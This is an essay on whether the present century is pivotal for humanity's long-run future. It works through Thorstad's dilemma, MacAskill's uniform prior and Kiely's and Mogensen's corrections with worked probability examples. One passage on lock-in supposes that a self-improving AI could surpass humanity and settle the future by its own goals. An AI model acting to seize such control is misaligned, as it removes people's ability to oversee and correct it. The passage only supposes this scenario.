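# The chance that our time is pivotal and the expected size of the future

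## The dilemma and the ideas it rests on

Some philosophers believe that people alive now have unusual power over the human future, because humanity might soon destroy itself or permanently set its course. This belief combines a claim about probability (our time is decisive) with a claim about size (the future at stake is very large). But the assumptions that make one claim easy to accept tend to undermine the other.

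In a world where humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction this century, and the same risk in every later century it reaches, it is easy to believe that our time may be decisive. But as the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) points out in *High risk, low reward*, the expected future of such a world is worth only four centuries of human life. The chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, and three 0.512, and the whole endless series adds up to four. The chance that humanity lasts a hundred centuries is about one in five billion.

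In a world where humanity will last a million centuries, far more is at stake, because making all of them better by one part in a hundred thousand would add the value of ten centuries. That is more than the first world can expect to have in total. But the decisive moment could fall in any of those million centuries, so before we look at any evidence, the chance that it falls in ours is one in a million.

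So our century is more likely to be decisive in the first world, but more is at stake in the decisive century in the second. Multiplying the chance by the stake gives nearly the same answer in both. In the first world, averting extinction this century gains five centuries on average (this one and the four expected after it), and a fifth of five is one. In the second, a millionth of a million is also one. The results match this closely only because both cases rest on very simple assumptions. The first assumes that the danger never changes, and the second assumes complete ignorance of when the decisive century comes. Much of the dispute is over whether anything like those assumptions is true.

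### Expected value and existential risk

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, define the expected value of an option as the average of the values it might result in, each weighted by its probability. When there is a single stake to win and otherwise nothing, this means multiplying the chance by the stake. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) explains the idea with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3, whether or not it wins.

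Greaves and MacAskill then do the same calculation for people. If there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, and ten billion people live in each century, the expected number of future people is still at least 100 trillion. An asteroid-deflection system that cost $20 billion and cut the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. For comparison, they estimate that saving a life with antimalarial bednets costs around $4,000.

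This style of reasoning underlies longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. It relies on both arithmetic and the moral premise that a life matters equally whenever someone lives it. Given that premise, a tiny change in the probability of survival can outweigh a large and certain benefit today. Longtermists multiply the probability of each outcome by its value because they see no other way to compare the two.

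The result depends heavily on what comes after the danger. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, the expected number of future people would be about 40 billion instead of 100 trillion. The same asteroid system would then save about 20,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of a million dollars each.

A lasting risk affects the expected number of future people differently from a one-time risk. Greaves and MacAskill observe that even a 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% credence in a much bigger future, with a trillion beings per century for 100 million years instead of ten billion per century for one million years, multiplies it by a hundred. This is right for a danger humanity faces once. But a danger that returns every century makes very long futures almost impossible to reach, and those futures supply nearly all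 of the expected number.

The dangers in question are existential risks, which Nick Bostrom (2002) defined in *Existential Risks* as risks of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A stable worldwide tyranny could qualify even if nobody died. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that people who study these risks worry at least as much about non-extinction outcomes as about extinction. Most of the mathematical models still treat existential catastrophe as extinction, because it is simple to set the value that follows extinction at zero.

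The argument that extinction is in a class of its own goes back to the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. He asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would prevent all future lives. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) concludes that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

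The 20% risk in the first invented world is close to estimates that people in this field give for the present century, several of which Thorstad collects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. These estimates cover only one century, so arriving at the four-century figure also requires assuming that the risk stays the same afterwards.

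### The hinge of history

The debate takes its name from a phrase of Parfit's. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) traces the claim through three decades of his work. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He reasoned that rapid scientific and technological change would soon give people even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he suggested that this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe, since there may be no other intelligent life in the observable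 universe.

Parfit said surprisingly little to defend this claim. MacAskill finds no argument for it in Parfit's books and only one in his talk. Parfit argues there that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that this danger will be less critical once people have settled others. MacAskill describes two broader views of history that would support the claim.

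The first idea is the time of perils, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A civilisation enters this period when it acquires the means to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to control them. Humanity entered it with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may make it more dangerous. On this view, within a few centuries people either destroy themselves or reduce the danger to a low level, by learning to manage the risks or by spreading out so far that no single disaster can reach them all.

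The second is lock-in, an event after which nobody can change the values or institutions that govern the future. The best-known version, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, involves artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings. An AI system able to improve its own intelligence might become more capable than all of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. What happens to the reachable universe would from then on depend on the goals of the system or of whoever controlled it. MacAskill's (2019) earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, credits Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motivations of the next, by whatever technology.

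The dilemma raises different problems for the time of perils and for lock-in. A time of perils threatens to make the future short, and anyone who believes in it has to explain why the danger will ever pass. Lock-in can happen even if the world lasts for billions of years. In that case the future is large, but it is hard to believe that, out of all those years, the moment that settles everything is about now.

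### Pivotal times and influential times

Because "important" is too vague to calculate with, MacAskill uses a measure he calls influentialness, the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. The hinge of history hypothesis is then the claim that we live at the most influential time ever. In the later work, he discusses the version that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

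He chose this definition to help answer whether altruists should spend now or save. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, and someone who cares about the next billion years gives up very little of that time by waiting. MacAskill thinks this favours investing by default, though an unusually good opportunity to act now could justify spending instead. His definition therefore counts only direct spending, not investment, which for him includes recruiting more altruists. He excludes investment because money passed forward can make almost any early generation look powerful.

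A pivotal time is one at which events largely settle how the long-run future goes. A time can be pivotal without being influential in MacAskill's sense, because people may be unable to act on the fact that it is pivotal. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but is in no position to know it. The hunter-gatherer lives at a pivotal time but has very little influence, because no amount of resources would help someone who didn't know how to use them.

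Knowledge can also be useless. In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2020), Wiblin supposes that a random number generator will determine the future and that nothing can stop it. A great deal would depend on the moment the numbers came out, but one extra person could make no difference.

The first half of the dilemma is only about pivotal times. A 20% risk makes it fairly likely that this century settles whether there is a future, but it does not show that anyone knows how to lower the risk or could do so with a reasonable amount of resources. MacAskill accepts this, writing that if the danger were high and irreducible, the time of perils would be only of historical interest. It is also possible to underestimate influence, because influentialness depends on what people *could* do. Someone in 1910 who knew what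 Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics counts as highly influential on this definition, even if they never tried.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022), a reply to MacAskill, argues that his measure is less clear than it looks. MacAskill says that the probabilities in the measure are ours, yet he counts past people's ignorance against them. Mogensen thinks this can be fixed by asking which action past people would have chosen by their own judgment if they had tried to do the most good, and then valuing that action by ours. He is less hopeful about the distinction between direct spending and investing. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, while changing a society's values for centuries seems to count as direct spending, and it is hard to see why the two are classed differently.

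Mogensen's other complaint is central to the dilemma. For Parfit, the hinge of history is a time when human survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes that a vast number of people will in fact live. Someone who *knew* MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction, because it implies that humanity will not go extinct for a very long time. It therefore matters a good deal whether a large future means one that will happen or one that would happen if people avoided a catastrophe.

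### The uniform prior

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence for it. MacAskill uses the example of the funniest person in Scotland, which has a little over five million inhabitants. With no information about anyone's jokes, the chance that a given inhabitant is the funniest person in the country is about one in five million, and the chance that they are the funniest in the world is one in several billion. MacAskill sets the prior for influence in the same way. If N people ever live, each has a prior chance of 1/N of being the most influential of them, and the same rule applies to centuries.

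If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, N could be a trillion trillion. The prior chance that any one of us is among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. Evidence can raise a tiny prior, but MacAskill argued that informal reasoning about future technologies is much too weak to make this one substantial.

In 2019, he put the probability that we live at the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made-up and unstable. The estimate allowed for several ways in which the present is unusual, namely rapid economic growth, a small population and people living on only one planet. He has since changed his mind about the evidence. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that people who reasoned in detail about mechanisms had done better at predicting Covid-19, solar power and AI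 than people who expected broad trends to continue. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once.

The implications of the uniform prior depend entirely on N, the number of centuries civilisation lasts. MacAskill made this explicit in a note added to the 2019 post in March 2020. The chance that this century is the most influential is 1/N if civilisation lasts for N centuries, and the claim he finds so improbable is that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. If there were only ever ten centuries, the same rule would give each a one in ten chance, and living in the most influential one would not be an extraordinary coincidence.

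MacAskill had already noticed a problem with using this to defend the hinge of history. In 2019 he wrote that the word "unusual" is essential to the idea of a time of perils. If extinction risk is high and will stay high indefinitely, "the future is not huge in expectation", and we lose the grounds for strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are what matter most about our actions). The later chapter repeats the passage but concludes only that we lose the reason for thinking that reducing extinction risk has enormous value. In 2020 he similarly told Wiblin that a century would not be particularly exceptional if risk rose during it and then stayed high for many millennia. He doesn't work out in any of these places how much value a lasting risk removes.

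Ord had proposed a different prior that favours early centuries. A commenter on the 2019 post replied to him with an argument that combined both halves of the dilemma. On Ord's prior, high influence is reasonably likely if the future is short but still very unlikely if it is long, so the commenter concluded that the new prior does not restore the case for working on existential risk. Ord replied that the size of a vast future can make up for its small probability.

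## Why a likely early end makes it more likely that we are pivotal

MacAskill gets his figure of a trillion trillion future people by supposing that humanity settles 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars with as many people as now live on Earth. He compares the resulting prior, one in a million trillion, to the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even with a much smaller future of a hundred trillion people, the chance is still one in a hundred million, about the same as winning the lottery.

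The uniform prior behind these figures follows from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who ever exists. Mogensen illustrates it with a party of 20 guests, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being the one the host most admires.

But nobody knows N, the number of people who will ever live. Humanity might last for billions of years or die out within decades, so a prior has to allow for both. MacAskill's first attempt to do this contained a mistake, and correcting it greatly raises the chance that we are pivotal.

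### Averaging in the wrong place

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill averaged over the uncertainty about how long civilisation will last. He assumed it could last at most a trillion years, roughly until the last stars form naturally, and gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, and 0.01% of that is a million, so civilisation's expected future was at least a million centuries. He therefore set the prior chance that our century is the most influential at one in a million. He thought the last centuries of history were less likely to be the most influential, because fewer people would come after them. Spreading the chance evenly over only the first tenth of history raised the prior for our century to one in 100,000.

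William Kiely argued in the comments on the post that even the higher figure was far too low. If civilisation ends this century, ours is the most influential century left, because it is the only one left. The chance that ours is the most influential remaining century must therefore be at least as high as the chance that it is the last. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction this century above one in 100,000 already has a higher prior than MacAskill's. Kiely compared our century only with later ones, so in his calculations N is the number of centuries starting with ours.

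Ord noticed the same tension. A civilisation can have an expected future of a million centuries and still face a 50% chance of extinction in the next century. In that case, the prior that the next century is pivotal should be at least 50%, not one in a million.

MacAskill's million centuries come entirely from the one-in-ten-thousand chance that civilisation reaches the end of star formation. His calculation leaves out the other 99.99% of the probability, which affects the prior most. If civilisation died out within a thousand centuries in all the other cases, the prior would be at least about 0.1%, or at least about 1% if it died out within a hundred.

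In the party example, dividing 1 by the average number of guests gives the wrong chance of being the most admired. Suppose a guest knows only that there will be either 2 guests or 1,000, and that both are equally likely. The chance of being the most admired is 1/2 at the small party and 1/1,000 at the large one. Averaging these gives 25.05%, nearly all of it from the small party. Dividing 1 by the average number of guests, 501, would give only 0.2%.

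The correct method is to work out the chance for each possible size, weight it by the probability of that size, and add up the results. Probability textbooks call this the law of total probability. Mogensen, who credits Kiely with raising similar points, uses it to derive the prior formally. Writing E for an expected value, the result is:

P(most influential) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

MacAskill had calculated 1/E(N) instead. The two are equal only when N is known for certain. Otherwise E(1/N) is larger, so the mistake makes the prior too low.

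Calculating the prior from the expected length of the future can be a very large mistake, because the prior depends mostly on short futures and the expected length mostly on long ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this century is the last and a 99% chance that civilisation lasts a million centuries. The short future adds one percentage point to the prior, while the long one adds about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But the short future adds only a hundredth of a century to the expected length, while the long one adds 990,000 centuries.

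### Kiely's two examples

Kiely worked through two cases in a spreadsheet. In one, civilisation faces a constant 1% risk of extinction per century for a thousand centuries. Each possible lifespan adds its probability, divided by its length in centuries, to the prior that we are pivotal. The 1% chance that civilisation lasts one century adds 1%, the 0.99% chance that it lasts exactly two adds 0.495%, and the 0.98% chance that it lasts exactly three adds 0.327%. The whole series comes to about 4.65%.

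In this example, futures of ten centuries or fewer have a combined probability of less than 10%, but they account for more than 60% of the prior and only about 0.5% of the expected length of 100 centuries. Dividing 1 by that expected length would give a prior of 1%.

In the other example, there is a 10% chance of extinction this century. If civilisation survives, it is completely safe until the thousandth century, when it ends for certain. There are only two possible lengths, so the sum is short:

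10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000 = 10.09%

The expected length is about 900 centuries, so the faulty method gives 1/900, or about 0.111%. Restricting the prior to the first tenth of history, as MacAskill did, would raise this to 1.11%. Kiely pointed out that both figures must be wrong, because both are lower than the 10% chance that this century is the last.

He also checked whether the priors for all possible centuries add up to 100%, as they should, because exactly one century will be the most influential. If each of MacAskill's ten billion possible centuries has a one in a million chance, the total is a million percent. With Kiely's method the total is 100%, because a century's chance depends partly on how likely civilisation is to reach it.

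Within a future of a given length, the uniform prior gives every century the same chance of being the most influential. But early centuries have a higher chance overall, because they exist in more of the possible futures. With a constant risk of 1% per century, this century has a 4.65% chance of being the most influential, and the hundredth has about 0.22%. This doesn't require a separate assumption, such as Ord's, that influence tends to come early.

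The prior also determines how much evidence someone would need. MacAskill measures the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. He says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. Raising a prior of one in a hundred million to a 10% credence takes a factor of about 10 million, but raising a prior of 4.65% to 10% takes only about 2.3, which is less than that one trial would provide.

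### Thirteen orders of magnitude

Mogensen applies the correction to people instead of centuries. He supposes a 10% chance that the current generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people alive now or in the future. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives a probability of one in 77,000, and the possibility of a longer future can only increase it. One in 77,000 is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

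MacAskill's later chapter assumes that a trillion trillion people will live, so the comparison is not quite like for like, though his figure is correct given that assumption. To account for the risk of extinction, Mogensen suggests that the hypothesis should require only an astronomical *expected* population, which someone who thinks we may soon go extinct can still accept. The prior is then E(1/N), and a huge expected population no longer makes it tiny.

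Mogensen considers whether MacAskill could defend the argument by counting people who have already died. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen argues that this does not help, because an altruist deciding whether to spend money or save it cannot send it to the past, so only the comparison with future people matters, and because MacAskill himself believes that the present is more influential than any earlier time. Counting past people also makes little difference to the arithmetic. If there is a 10% chance that the total stops at about 100 billion, the prior is still about one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

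MacAskill accepted the correction in a reply to Kiely under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, writing that he had "messed up this bit" and should have used the harmonic mean instead of the arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean of N is 1/E(1/N), so its reciprocal is E(1/N), the right prior. In Kiely's example, with a 10% risk this century and safety afterwards, the arithmetic mean is about 900 centuries, but the harmonic mean is just under 10. MacAskill kept his conclusion, however, because he thinks that only the large futures matter for deciding what to do.

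### Being pivotal as evidence of a short future

Learning that our time is pivotal would also make an early end more likely. Suppose someone in Kiely's early-danger example learned that this century was the most influential one remaining. They should then be about 99% confident that it was also the last, because 10 of the 10.09 percentage points come from futures that end this century.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, builds an argument on this pattern. He imagines that 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out during a time of perils, and 100 trillion if it survives. In both cases, 10 billion people live through the perils, and nobody else is as important as they are. A person picked at random has a 1 in 10 chance of belonging to this group if the future is short, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance if it is long. Someone who starts 95% confident in the long future, and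 then takes into account that they belong to the group, should end up 98.1% confident in the short one.

This is a variation on the doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie, which uses a person's birth rank instead of their importance. Mogensen puts the number of people born before us at about 60 billion, and a randomly chosen person is far more likely to have that position in a short history than in a long one. A common reply is that we should give more credence to worlds that contain more observers, a principle called the self-indication assumption. This extra credence exactly offsets the evidence from birth rank. Mogensen also rejects the original doomsday argument, but he argues that its flaw does not carry over to the version about importance. He suggests that we could avoid the gloomy conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

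The self-indication assumption justifies MacAskill's original calculation only for someone who has no idea where in history they live. It multiplies the probability of each length n by n, which cancels the 1/n in the sum and leaves 1/E(N). But we know that our century is the first of those that remain. Taking this into account removes the extra weight on long futures, so the answer is E(1/N) again.

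### The prior and the length of the future under constant risk

The following calculation is an original illustration, which extends Kiely's constant-risk example to any level of risk. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk r in every century. It lasts exactly n centuries, counting this one, if it survives n − 1 of them and then dies out in the next. The probability of this is r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹. To get the prior, we divide by n and add up the results for every n:

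prior = Σ r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ / n = r/(1 − r) × Σ (1 − r)ⁿ / n

The last sum is a standard series that equals ln(1/r), the natural logarithm of 1/r. So the prior chance that this century is the most influential one remaining is r/(1 − r) × ln(1/r).

The expected number of later centuries is the sum of the chances of reaching each one, (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …, which equals (1 − r)/r. When we multiply this by the prior, the fractions cancel, leaving ln(1/r).

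| Risk per century (r) | Prior that this century is the most influential remaining | Expected later centuries | Product, ln(1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 4.65% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 999 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.0014% | about 1 million | 13.8 |

The top row is Thorstad's high-risk world. Half of the 40% prior comes from the chance that this century is the last. The other half comes from futures that last longer but are still short enough for this century to have a good chance of ranking first.

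From the top row to the bottom, the expected future grows 250,000-fold, but the product grows less than ninefold, because each tenfold cut in risk adds only about 2.3 to it. Under constant risk, a longer expected future therefore comes with an almost proportionally smaller chance that ours is the most influential century. Under MacAskill's original method, the two would have cancelled almost exactly. His prior would have been the reciprocal of the expected length including this century. That length is 1/r, so the prior would have been r, and the product of the two is always 1.

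His method is therefore not badly wrong in a world like this. It underestimates the prior about twofold in the top row and about fourteenfold in the bottom row. The error becomes enormous when the future is likely to be either very short or very long. That is roughly the situation Parfit described, in which humanity either dies out soon or spreads through the galaxy.

The near-cancellation fails in the same situation. In Kiely's early-danger example, the prior is 10.09% and the expected number of later centuries is 899, so their product is about 91. If civilisation stayed safe until its millionth century instead of its thousandth, the prior would still be just over 10%, but the product would be about 90,000. A century can therefore have a high chance of being the most influential even when the expected future is enormous, provided that the danger passes.

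These products don't measure the value of an action, because they multiply a chance that comes mostly from short futures by a length that comes mostly from long ones. We can instead multiply separately for each possible future and then average the results. In a future of exactly n centuries, ours has a 1/n chance of being the most influential and n − 1 centuries follow it, so the product is always less than one. The average over all possible futures is 1 minus the prior, or about 0.6 in the top row of the table and almost exactly 1 in the bottom row. In the example with a million safe centuries, this method gives 0.9 instead of 90,000.

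The prior also doesn't account for whether anyone can change the future. Another commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* observed that the possibility of a short future that nobody can change adds a lot to the probability that our time is the most influential, but almost nothing to the good we can expect to do.

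## Which size of the future sets the stakes

In his reply to Kiely under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill wrote that being the most influential person in a future with few people matters much less than being the most influential in a populous one, "and it's only the latter that we care about." He proposed that longtermists assume a populous future when they decide what to do and apply the uniform prior within it, which makes the chance that we are pivotal tiny again.

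He was writing about people, but the argument is easier to follow with centuries. If N is the number of centuries that will actually exist, starting with this one, it has four premises:

1. In a future of N centuries, each has a 1/N chance of being the most influential.
2. The longer the future actually is, the more its most influential century matters.
3. Short futures therefore matter too little to affect what longtermists should do.
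4. In the long futures that remain, 1/N is tiny.

It follows that longtermists should act as if some other century is almost certainly the most influential.

### Why the length of the future cancels out

The third premise doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose that N centuries are at stake in a future of N centuries. If the future is one century long, we are certain to be in the decisive century, but it decides only one century. If the future is a million centuries long, the decisive century settles all million, but we have only a one in a million chance of being in it. In every case the chance multiplied by the stake is

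1/N × N = 1

Uncertainty about N makes no difference, because the quantity being averaged equals one for every N. Each possible future therefore counts in proportion to its probability, regardless of its size. For example, a one-century future with a 10% chance supplies 10% of the total. A longtermist who accepts the first two premises in this form has no reason to ignore short futures.

Long futures do dominate the choice that interests MacAskill, which is whether to spend money now or save it. Suppose a gift would improve the whole future by a tenth of a percent if spent in the decisive century, and would achieve nothing if spent at any other time. If the future lasts one century, spending the gift now gains a thousandth of a century and saving it gains nothing. If the future lasts a million centuries, spending it now still gains only a thousandth of a century on average, but saving it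 for the decisive century gains almost a thousand centuries. Wrongly saving therefore loses far less than wrongly spending.

This assumes that the money lasts and that someone recognises the decisive century when it arrives. In the comments on the 2019 post, MacAskill argued that a small donor could earn at least 2% a year and should put the yearly chance of losing the money below that. He counted a fund that drifts from its founders' values as a loss. One commenter doubted the figure and had the impression that very few institutions founded on particular values still held them a century later.

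If money can't be passed on indefinitely, the fourth premise becomes weaker too. MacAskill considers the case where we can send resources only about a thousand years ahead. We would then have to compare our century only with the next few, and a uniform prior over ten centuries would give ours a 10% chance of being the most influential. He replies that people alive today are still unlikely to be the most influential of everyone who will live in that period. He also thinks the usual reasons for believing we are special, such as fast growth and living on a single planet, apply about equally well to the next few centuries.

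### How long the future could have been

Kiely disputed the second premise, that the stakes depend on the actual size of the future. He asked MacAskill to consider something like a Great Filter ahead of us, an obstacle that a civilisation must get past in order to last. His example was handing the future over to a benevolent artificial general intelligence. If people manage it, life more or less inevitably flourishes for billions of years, and if they fail, they die out fairly soon. Some of the people who fail might be altruists who saved their money for a better moment. Kiely argued that their choices were still highly relevant, even though their world has a small population, because they had the power to make that population large.

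The stake in a decision is the difference between its possible outcomes. When a child dies because a doctor failed to treat a curable infection, the loss is the decades the child would have lived, and it is no smaller because the child's actual life was short.

MacAskill's definition of influentialness supports Kiely's view, since it is based on how much good people could do, whether or not they do it. In a footnote, MacAskill also accepts that a time before lock-in could be very influential if people living then had the opportunity to prevent extinction.

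The actual and potential size of the future can differ enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a preventable extinction this century, and that humanity otherwise lasts a million centuries. For each branch, the table multiplies its probability by the chance that this century ranks first and by the stake, measured by actual and by potential size.

| | Extinction this century | Survival |
|---|---|---|
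| Probability | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that this century ranks first | 100% | one in a million |
| Actual size | 1 century | 1 million centuries |
| Potential size | 1 million centuries | 1 million centuries |
| Expected stake, using actual size | 0.1 centuries | 0.9 centuries |
| Expected stake, using potential size | 100,000 centuries | 0.9 centuries |

With actual size, the two branches add up to one century, as the cancellation requires, but with potential size they add up to about 100,000 centuries. Nearly all of that larger total comes from the branch that MacAskill wanted to set aside. People would gain roughly 100,000 centuries by removing the danger completely, and about 100 centuries by removing a thousandth of it.

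The short branch has this potential only if people can avert the catastrophe and humanity is safe afterwards. If the extinction was unavoidable, the potential size is also one century. If a new 10% danger arrived every century, the expected stake would be only one century, as with a constant 20% risk.

### A hypothesis that includes survival

MacAskill's later chapter rules out a short future by definition, because its version of the hinge of history hypothesis requires that an astronomical number of people live. If humanity dies out this century, the hypothesis is false, however much power people had to prevent the extinction. Mogensen therefore objects that preventing extinction would lose its urgency if we knew the hypothesis to be true.

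The definition also makes the hypothesis less likely as the risk of extinction grows. With a 10% risk this century, its probability can be at most 90%, and with a 60% risk, at most 40%. But if people can reduce the risk, a 60% risk surely makes the century more decisive than a 10% risk does.

I don't think the point about urgency is quite right, because humanity might survive only thanks to efforts to prevent extinction.

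Whether MacAskill's hypothesis is true depends partly on what people decide to do, so they can't use it to make the decision. They need to know how likely humanity is to survive with the work and without it. Similarly, knowing that a patient will recover because of an operation is no reason to cancel the operation. Mogensen's revision avoids the problem because it requires only that the *expected* population be astronomical, which leaves open whether humanity survives.

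### Why the two branches stand or fall together

MacAskill's side has a good answer to Kiely. MacAskill thinks Parfit might not have called the hypothesis very likely, but would have agreed that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential of the trillions upon trillions of people who will ever live. Anyone who accepts this conditional claim, and doesn't think humanity is almost certain to destroy itself, has to give the hypothesis itself a substantial probability. MacAskill puts it at more than 10%.

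Someone who believes that we are at the hinge of history and that the risk of extinction is one in six must also believe that there is a five in six chance that we will survive and turn out to have been the most influential of trillions of people. Similarly, a patient may have a five in six chance of surviving the most dangerous operation of their life and living for decades afterwards. If they do, the day of the operation will still have been the most dangerous day of their life. Under the uniform prior, however, it is nearly impossible that we will survive and turn out to have been the most influential of so many people.

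Kiely's short branch therefore can't have a large potential size unless the long branch is remarkable too. To see how much this matters, let h be the probability that the hinge story is true. In that story, people face a one in six danger that they can overcome, N centuries follow if they succeed, and no other century matters as much. There is then a probability of h × 5/6 that the future lasts N centuries and ours is the most influential. The uniform prior allows this a probability of at most 1/N, which means that h can be at most 1.2/N. The expected stake in the short branch, using potential size, is

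h × 1/6 × N ≤ 1.2/N × 1/6 × N = 0.2

The short branch is worth at most a fifth of a century, however long the future might be. For the 10% danger in the table, the same calculation gives about a ninth of a century instead of 100,000 centuries. The cancellation therefore occurs again, even though the stakes now depend on the future's potential size.

This argument is compatible with a one in six chance of extinction, but it makes it very unlikely that preventing extinction is both possible and enough to secure a vast, safe future. Someone who accepts the argument could keep the one in six estimate and conclude that the danger is unavoidable, or that more dangers will follow. MacAskill argues that anyone who can't believe we are among the most influential people ever has to reject the Bostrom-Yudkowsky account of superintelligence, because that account implies that we are. *Some initial thoughts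 on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* interprets the chapter as rejecting the time of perils view as well, and criticizes MacAskill for giving no figures for his prior or for his credence after considering the evidence.

### What the argument needs

The argument assumes that the survivors came through the same danger that would otherwise have killed them. Suppose instead that a new technology has a one in six chance of being lethal unless people take precautions, and is otherwise harmless. If they take no precautions, they die out in the first case and survive in the second. The survivors' century didn't determine whether humanity survived, so their long future contains no extraordinary coincidence, but the people who died out could still have saved a vast future. MacAskill could reply that influentialness depends on expected good, so precautions can count even if they turn out to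 be unnecessary. He could also apply the uniform prior to the future's potential size instead of its actual size. This would amount to a leverage penalty, which lowers a person's prior chance of affecting N lives as N grows.

It also assumes that no later century matters as much as ours. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that people may have to survive a less influential century to reach a more influential one. If the risk of extinction is 1% this century and 10% in the next, this century isn't the most influential, but everything that depends on surviving the next century also depends on surviving this one. Preventing extinction now could then be very valuable even though the hinge of history hypothesis is false.

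This helps Kiely less than it might seem, because a long future can't contain many such centuries. With a one in six risk in each, humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving twelve of them and about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving fifty. If twelve of a million centuries are this dangerous, the prior chance that ours is one of them is only twelve in a million. MacAskill similarly says in the post that being in one of the ten most influential times is ten times more likely than being in the single most influential one, but still extremely unlikely.

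The most disputed assumption is the uniform prior. In his comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord objected that the prior "proves too much", because it implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, even after we look at the evidence. He compared this to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists that they needn't run an experiment because counting observers has already shown which theory of the universe is correct. Ord didn't consider the objection decisive, and it is weaker against the corrected prior, which allows extinction to be likely unless the future it would destroy is both vast and within our power to save.

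Ord's other reason for rejecting the uniform prior is that extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so if either happens early, it can't happen later. This makes early centuries more likely to be decisive, and we seem to live in an early century. Another commenter replied that this replaces one coincidence with another, because if humanity has a vast future, it is already astonishing that we are among the first people in it. The commenter saw three possible explanations: we are extremely lucky, we aren't really early (perhaps because the future is short or we live in a simulation), or early people don't have unusual influence after all.

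Finally, the limit of a fifth of a century doesn't yet account for the evidence that our time is pivotal. MacAskill argued that this evidence is at most moderately strong, since many earlier periods, such as the Reformation and the world wars, would also have seemed decisive to people at the time. If just one century in a hundred falsely seems decisive to the people living in it, the Bayes factor is at most 100. But a factor of 100 would multiply the small probability h by about 100 and raise the limit to about 20 centuries, so the short branch could matter a great deal even on MacAskill's own estimate of the evidence.

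### Ranking first and expected influence

All of these calculations use the chance that our century ranks first, but someone deciding how to use their resources needs to compare their best option today with the average value of the options people might have later. In MacAskill's example, a person's best option today is worth 1 unit, and someone in the future has an equal chance of an option worth 2 units or one worth half a unit. The future option is worth 1.25 units on average, so the person should pass their resources on. If the chance of the better future option were only 10%, the average would be 0.65, and they should spend the resources themselves.

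If the future option has a 40% chance of being better, the two measures give different results. The present is more likely to rank first, because it has a 60% chance of offering the better opportunity. But the future option is worth 1.1 units on average, so the person should still pass the resources on.

A commenter replying to Kiely under the 2019 post argued that Kiely's method is useful for finding the century most likely to be the most influential, but that a decision depends on which century has the highest *expected* influence.

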